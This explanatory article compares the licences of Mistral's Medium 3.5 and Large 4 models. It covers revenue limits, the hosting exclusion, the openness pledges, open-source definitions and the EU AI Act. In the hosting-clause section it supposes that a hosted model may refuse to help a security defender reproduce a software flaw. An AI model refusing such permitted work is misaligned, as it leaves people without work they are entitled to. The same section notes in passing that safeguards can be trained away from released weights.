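Medium 3.5 is harder to excuse because Mistral classes it as a generalist model, although it promotes it for coding. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) dates the model to 28 April 2026. The company's model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, calls it "our first flagship merged model", with instruction following, reasoning and coding in a single set of weights. It replaced both Devstral 2 in Mistral's coding tool and the general models in its chatbot.

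In the model card, Mistral describes the Modified MIT License as allowing commercial and non-commercial use "with exceptions for companies with large revenue". A company below the revenue limit can therefore sell what it builds with the model. AI Productivity wrongly told readers that they could run and retrain the model but "just can't sell what you build with it".

The model card for Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* doesn't give the licence's revenue limit. The limit is probably $20 million a month, as in the Devstral 2 licence, which has the same name. The Medium 3.5 licence file is 1.7 kilobytes and the Devstral 2 licence is about 1,700 characters, which suggests that Mistral reused the text. The similar length doesn't prove that the limit is the same, since a different number could take up as much space. A company with revenue near $20 million a month would need to check the licence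 file before using the model.

The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5* presented the licence as a switch away from Apache 2.0. That is fair in comparison with Large 3 or Small 4, which Mistral had released under Apache 2.0 six weeks earlier, but the new model was more open than Medium 3 and 3.1, whose weights Mistral never released publicly. According to heise's launch report (2026), a customer could run Medium 3.5 on four GPUs.

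Outside developers have adapted the model. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has listed 13 retrained versions and 34 compressed ones, but it showed no hosting company offering the model through the site. The revenue limit may be part of the reason, because the big cloud companies are far above it, but a lack of demand could also explain the absence.

On the strict reading of the pledge, Medium 3.5 is a breach, because it is a general-purpose model and a company with large revenue is not free to use it at all, let alone "in any capacity". On the loose reading, Mistral was still keeping the pledge because of Small 4.

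### Mensch's promise of June 2026

On 16 June 2026 Arthur Mensch said that Mistral's upcoming model and later ones would be "open-weight". This went further than the January 2025 pledge in one respect, because it was not limited to general-purpose models. Withholding a new model's weights, as Mistral did with Medium 3, would plainly break it.

Mensch promised much less about what people could do with the weights, though. In 2025 Mistral had named a licence and promised that people could use the models "in any capacity", whereas an open-weight model can have any licence. Large 2 was open-weight under the MRL, and Mistral could return to that licence for every future model without breaking Mensch's promise.

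### Large 4: the preview and the missing licence

Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. *Introducing Mistral Large 4* called it "our largest and most capable model to date" and said, "Weights drop end of this month." Until then, the public could use the model only through the API, while security specialists and state authorities tested it for dangerous abilities.

Three days later Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims, pointed out in *Mistral Large 4* (2026) that the announcement used "open-weight" six times although neither the weights nor the licence was available. Mistral's technical documentation listed both as "Coming soon", while it listed the licence of the model's predecessor as "Apache 2.0". The criticism was accurate, and the missing licence mattered more than the missing weights, because a company deciding that week whether to build on Large 4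 knew roughly when it could download the model but not whether it would be allowed to sell the result.

Mistral met its deadline for releasing Large 4's weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that the weights were on Hugging Face, after three more weeks of training. The next day, the German site KIberblick reviewed the licence and found it more generous than many had feared.

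### What the Large 4 licence allows

Mistral calls the Large 4 licence the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), it is another adapted MIT licence, and a short one. People may use, modify, further train and redistribute the model, commercially or not, and anyone who redistributes it only has to include the licence notice. Unsloth AI's compressed copy, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, is labelled with the same licence.

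The second paragraph makes an exception for any business that offers "Model as a Service", either itself or through an affiliated company. Such a business needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The exception has no revenue threshold, so it applies to a two-person host as well as to Amazon.

According to KIberblick, a company offers Model as a Service if outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint (an address to which their programs send requests) and have substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. The definition expressly excludes companies that sell a product in which the model performs fixed functions and companies that only forward requests to a model someone else runs. A company that uses Large 4 only internally is not offering a service to outsiders and needs no licence.

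The licence is hard to apply because it doesn't define "meaningful control over the inputs". If a company sells law firms software with a button that summarises a contract, the customer supplies the contract, but the company has written the instructions and built the model into one function. If the software has an empty chat box where a lawyer can ask anything, the customer controls nearly all the input, and the product starts to look like hosted access to the model. Many products have both features. KIberblick sensibly advises companies building such products to ask Mistral first, which they wouldn't have to do under Apache 2.0.

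### A freelancer, a hospital group and a hosting firm

Three imaginary users illustrate the practical differences. The first is a freelance programmer who builds software for clients. The second is a hospital group with monthly revenue of $30 million that wants to run a model on its own servers to search and summarise patient records. The third is a small hosting firm with monthly revenue of $1 million that rents out access to models.

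| User | Apache 2.0 (Large 3) | Devstral 2 licence | Large 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless clients get hosted access to the model itself |
| Hospital group, internal use | Allowed | Shut out | Allowed |
| Small hosting firm | Allowed | Allowed | Shut out |

Each excluded user could still ask Mistral for a separate licence. Under Apache 2.0 nobody has to.

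The freelancer is allowed to work with all the models, but a client may not be allowed to use the result. If the hospital group hires the freelancer to adapt Devstral 2, the freelancer can do the work, but the hospital group isn't allowed to use the adapted model. The same job is allowed with Large 4.

The Devstral 2 licence excludes the hospital group because its revenue is $10 million a month over the limit, even though the group sells no software and would keep the model in-house. Without a special agreement, its remaining option is Mistral's hosted service, which would mean sending the material to Mistral. Avoiding that is a main reason for a hospital to want open weights. Medium 3.5's licence would also exclude the group if its limit is also $20 million.

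The hosting firm, by contrast, may rent out Devstral 2 but may not rent out Large 4 to anyone. It probably can't rent Devstral 2 to the hospital group, because the revenue limit applies to the model "whether provided by Mistral AI or by a third party". The Large 4 licence requires such a firm to get permission for any commercial use, so the firm may well need permission even to use the model to help its own programmers.

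According to Stanciuc, even the compressed version of Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips. A hospital without such hardware would normally rent the model from a nearby host, which would need a licence from Mistral. The hosting clause therefore affects other organisations besides hosts, because few can run a trillion-parameter model themselves.

### Is any of this open source?

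None of the three licences is open source under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition, the usual test for software licences. The definition forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 licences discriminate against companies with large revenue and the people who work for them, and the Large 4 licence discriminates against the business of hosting models.

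Mistral has used the term "open source" loosely. Its model card for Medium 3.5 describes the terms as an "Open-source license". *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) quotes Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, calling the new model "ML4 OSS", where OSS normally means open-source software. In the same statement, Stock also correctly called it "the open-weight version".

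Large 4 also fails the pledge's own test. It is clearly general-purpose, since Mistral promoted it for coding, security, finance and law, and it reads images as well as text. Hosting is one way to use a model, so a licence that reserves hosting does not let everyone use the model in any capacity. On the strict reading, this is a breach. It is also a retreat from Large 3, which any company may host. The breach is narrower than Medium 3.5's, however, because most businesses, including very large ones, can do nearly everything with Large 4 that Apache 2.0 would have allowed.

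### The AI Act's exemptions

The wording has legal consequences in Europe. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties, chiefly writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence qualifies only if people can freely use, modify and redistribute the model. Disqualifying terms include restrictions based on the number of users and a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

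The Large 4 licence matches the last of these almost exactly. The list does not name a revenue limit like the one for Devstral 2, but such a limit works much like a limit on users, and excluded companies must also ask for a commercial licence. On the Commission's reading, Mistral therefore loses the exemptions with both licences. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which make the final decision on what the Act means.

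Mistral loses little by this. It has to prepare the documentation, but it would have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data even under Apache 2.0. The exemptions also don't apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. If Large 4 exceeds that threshold, it would not have qualified for the exemptions under any licence.

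### The argument over the hosting clause

Mistral AI said in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* that it wanted to give developers, businesses and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". Its best example is computer security. A hosted model may refuse to reproduce a software flaw that a defender needs to understand, and a provider may cut off access during an attack. A security team that runs Large 4 itself can set its own rules and inspect the model, and nobody else can switch it off. The licence allows all of this for anyone who has the hardware.

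None of these arguments is a reason to restrict hosts, and Mistral does not appear to have given one. Safety is an unlikely motive. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) notes that anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away, and the clause does not stop people from doing so on their own machines. Mistral is much more likely to be protecting its revenue. It sells access to Large 4 at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, and a rival host that had not paid to train the model could undercut it. Mistral gave a similar reason for restricting Codestral in 2024.

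Maier calls the clause "a reasonable business choice" but insists that the result is open weights, not open source in the strict sense. That seems right, if incomplete. Training a model of this size is expensive, and on the day of the release Mensch contrasted the roughly $6 billion Mistral had raised with the hundreds of billions raised by other laboratories. A company in that position has good reason to protect its hosting income, and a licence that charges only hosts is better for ordinary users than withholding the weights.

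But Mensch also said that open source was essential so that advanced AI "does not end up concentrated in the hands of a few actors", and the hosting clause works against this. KIberblick found that Nvidia and Microsoft offer Large 4, and companies of that size can easily negotiate with Mistral. Small European hosts have to ask permission, although they ought to be natural allies of a company that sells European independence. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement only from companies with revenue above $20 million, so the small hosting firm in the example could offer Kimi K3 but not Large 4. Mistral's documentation for its own hosted service lists models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek, so Mistral appears to host other developers' models while its licence restricts other companies from hosting Large 4.

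On 31 October, two days after publishing the weights, Mistral deprecated Medium 3.5 and Large 3 on its service in favour of Large 4. Large 4 was still its flagship when Maier reviewed it on 9 November. Mistral has said the model will be the foundation for "a new generation of specialized and optimized Mistral models". Under Mensch's promise, the company must publish those models' weights but can choose the licence for each one.
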